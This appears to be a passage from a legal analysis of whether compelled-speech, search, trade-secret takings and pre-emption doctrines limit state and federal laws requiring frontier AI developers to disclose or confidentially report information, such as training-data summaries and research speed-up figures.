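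The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, supports California against xAI. In its brief, described in *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*, the institute argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require the disclosure of accurate, useful information about commercial products.

Transformer reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. The fear is reasonable, because a summary of training data is more factual than an assessment of catastrophic risk and concerns a product people can use. If California can't require the summary, it will struggle to require the assessment. A victory for California would settle less, because developers could still argue that a judgment about danger differs from a list of datasets and that an internal model is not a product.

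### Searches and demands for records

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, but agencies can demand business records without a warrant. *Morton Salt*, the 1950 case that allows the FTC to investigate without suspecting a violation, sets three conditions. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's demand that salt producers report in detail on how they were obeying a court order.

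For the developer in the test case, a request for the start and finish dates of last year's research projects would easily meet these conditions if the agency had authority over the subject. A request for every internal message that mentions the new model would be easier to challenge as too broad, but a court would be more likely to narrow it than to cancel it.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) limits how an agency can enforce a demand for an AI developer's records. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could face six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement 5–4 because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced penalties for refusing. An agency can avoid this problem by issuing a subpoena that the developer can challenge before any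 penalty applies.

Unannounced inspections are harder to justify. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court held that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a workplace if the owner objects. A neutral inspection plan can be enough to get one, even without suspicion of a crime. Businesses in "closely regulated" industries have less protection, but in *Patel* the Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

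A government could argue that frontier AI belongs on that list. The Court left hotels off it partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public, whereas AI developers themselves warn of mass casualties. The developer would reply that the four industries had long histories of close supervision or detailed inspection rules, while most AI duties are less than two years old. The developer probably has the better argument for now, though each new licensing or inspection law would weaken it.

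The search objection is therefore strongest against surprise visits, unlimited demands for logs and direct access to company computers, and weak against routine reports. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court allowed the Treasury to require banks, without a warrant, to report large domestic cash transactions.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to register its pesticides, and objected when a new law let the agency publish some of it.

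The Court divided the data by date:

- **Before October 1972**, the pesticide law made no promise of confidentiality, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect secrecy.
- **From 1972 to 1978**, the law promised to protect data that companies marked as trade secrets. Publishing that data could be a taking.
- **After September 1978**, the law warned companies that EPA might disclose the data. A company that submitted it anyway had accepted this as the price of registration.

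Warning companies in advance that their disclosures could be published may not be enough to prevent a taking. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed officials to publish the lists if this could reduce risks to health. The federal appeals court that covers the state held that publication would be a taking, despite the warning. It did not accept that permission to sell a lawful product in the state was a valuable enough benefit to exchange for the recipes.

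In *Stolfi*, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that any use of Oregon's power to publish drug companies' trade secrets when the public interest requires it would be an unconstitutional taking. Even Judge Bea agreed, because Oregon's trade secret law had long contained a public-interest exception. Companies had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports by May 2020, and the state had never published one. A company whose secret Oregon did publish might have a stronger case. The second question in PhRMA's petition, as listed on SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* page, is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can reasonably expect their trade secrets to be protected at all.

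Trade secrets lose their value when competitors learn them, so requiring a confidential report is usually not a taking. A right to redact published documents, such as the one in SB 53, offers similar protection. The takings objection mostly threatens laws that force companies to publish training methods, detailed data sources or security designs without a right to redact them. xAI makes this argument against AB 2013, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). California can answer that a high-level summary need not reveal anything so valuable.

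Promising confidentiality can make it expensive for a later government to publish the reports. If an agency promises secrecy in 2027 and a legislature orders publication in 2029, the earlier reports would resemble the data Monsanto submitted from 1972 to 1978 under a similar promise. The government might still be able to publish them, since the usual remedy for a taking is compensation rather than a ban, but it could owe a developer far more than the fines in any state AI law.

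### The order against state AI laws

Federal law overrides state law under the Constitution, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. The order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025 therefore directed federal agencies to use other means:

- The Justice Department was to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states.
- The Commerce Department was to list burdensome state laws, including any that might compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment, and restrict some broadband funding for the states concerned.
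- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

The FCC instruction threatens state disclosure duties most directly. But Congress gave the FCC authority over communications by wire and radio, and after *Loper Bright* a court would decide for itself whether that authority covers a developer's safety reports. The argument that it does would be especially weak for an unreleased model used inside one company.

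The Justice Department has challenged state AI laws in court, though not in cases about frontier models. In April 2026 it joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The department claimed that the law violated equal protection, and xAI also argued that it compelled speech and regulated business outside Colorado (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*, 2026). Colorado had repealed the rules by July (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). In August the department supported xAI again, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). The department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the New York and Illinois laws.

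A challenge to the state laws would need a conflicting federal law or a constitutional objection. The order suggests an objection based on interstate commerce, that a single state should not regulate the whole country's AI industry. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, although nearly all the farms were elsewhere. A developer could still try to show that a state's rules burden interstate commerce far more than they benefit the public, but writing a quarterly summary costs little compared with rebuilding pig farms.

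### Pre-emption bills in Congress

Congress has the clearest power to override state laws, but has not used it for frontier AI. The Senate rejected a broad pre-emption proposal by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). By March 2026, supporters had twice failed to attach pre-emption to unrelated bills and were planning to add it to a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

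The bills differ in which state laws they would displace. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI for three years but let them regulate its use. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that the draft's transparency and audit duties would expire after the same three years unless Congress renewed them. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

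Representative Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would pre-empt only less stringent state laws. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte, her Republican co-sponsor, had not agreed to the changes.

"Less stringent" would need a careful definition. A state law might set a shorter deadline but lower fines, or require narrower but more frequent audits. If courts compared whole laws, one weak clause might cause an otherwise strict law to be pre-empted. Comparing each duty separately would require developers to follow the strictest parts of several laws.

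Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need. They can therefore block a broad pre-emption bill, but they would need Republican votes and Trump's signature to pass their own. The state laws will probably remain in force through at least early 2027.

### Publishing or reporting the research speed-up

Suppose a law requires the developer in the test case to calculate every quarter how much its new model speeds up research. The law could require the developer either to publish the figure on its website or to send it confidentially to an agency, along with the project dates on which it is based.

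| Objection | Publish the figure | Report it confidentially |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled speech | Serious, because the model is not for sale | Weak if the law asks only for facts |
| Search | None, until officials ask for the records behind the figure | Weak if the developer can challenge the demand first |
| Trade secrets | Plausible | Very weak while the agency keeps the secret |
| Pre-emption | Applies if a state passed the law | The same |

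A twofold speed-up is a fact, but a duty to publish it doesn't fit easily within *Zauderer* or *Stolfi*, which both concerned something customers could buy. The government would have to persuade a court to extend those cases to an internal tool, or defend the duty under strict scrutiny. Public safety is a compelling interest, but the developer could reply that a confidential report would serve it with less compelled speech. The cases on cash transactions and investment holdings are much closer to a duty to report confidentially. The government would lose part of this advantage if it also made the developer explain whether the speed-up was dangerous, because *NetChoice* could then apply.

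The developer could call the figure a trade secret because publishing it would give rivals useful information. The government's best answer is that rivals could not learn the developer's methods from the number 2. A court might accept that argument for a single figure but not for a list of projects, which could reveal what the developer is working on.

Confidential reporting could still inform the public. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court stopped North Carolina from making professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their money reached charity, but said the state could publish the fundraisers' financial filings itself. An agency could similarly collect developers' speed-up figures and publish an average. That would reduce the compelled-speech problem and, with enough companies, the trade secret problem. With only two developers, however, each could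 work out the other's figure by doubling the average and subtracting its own.
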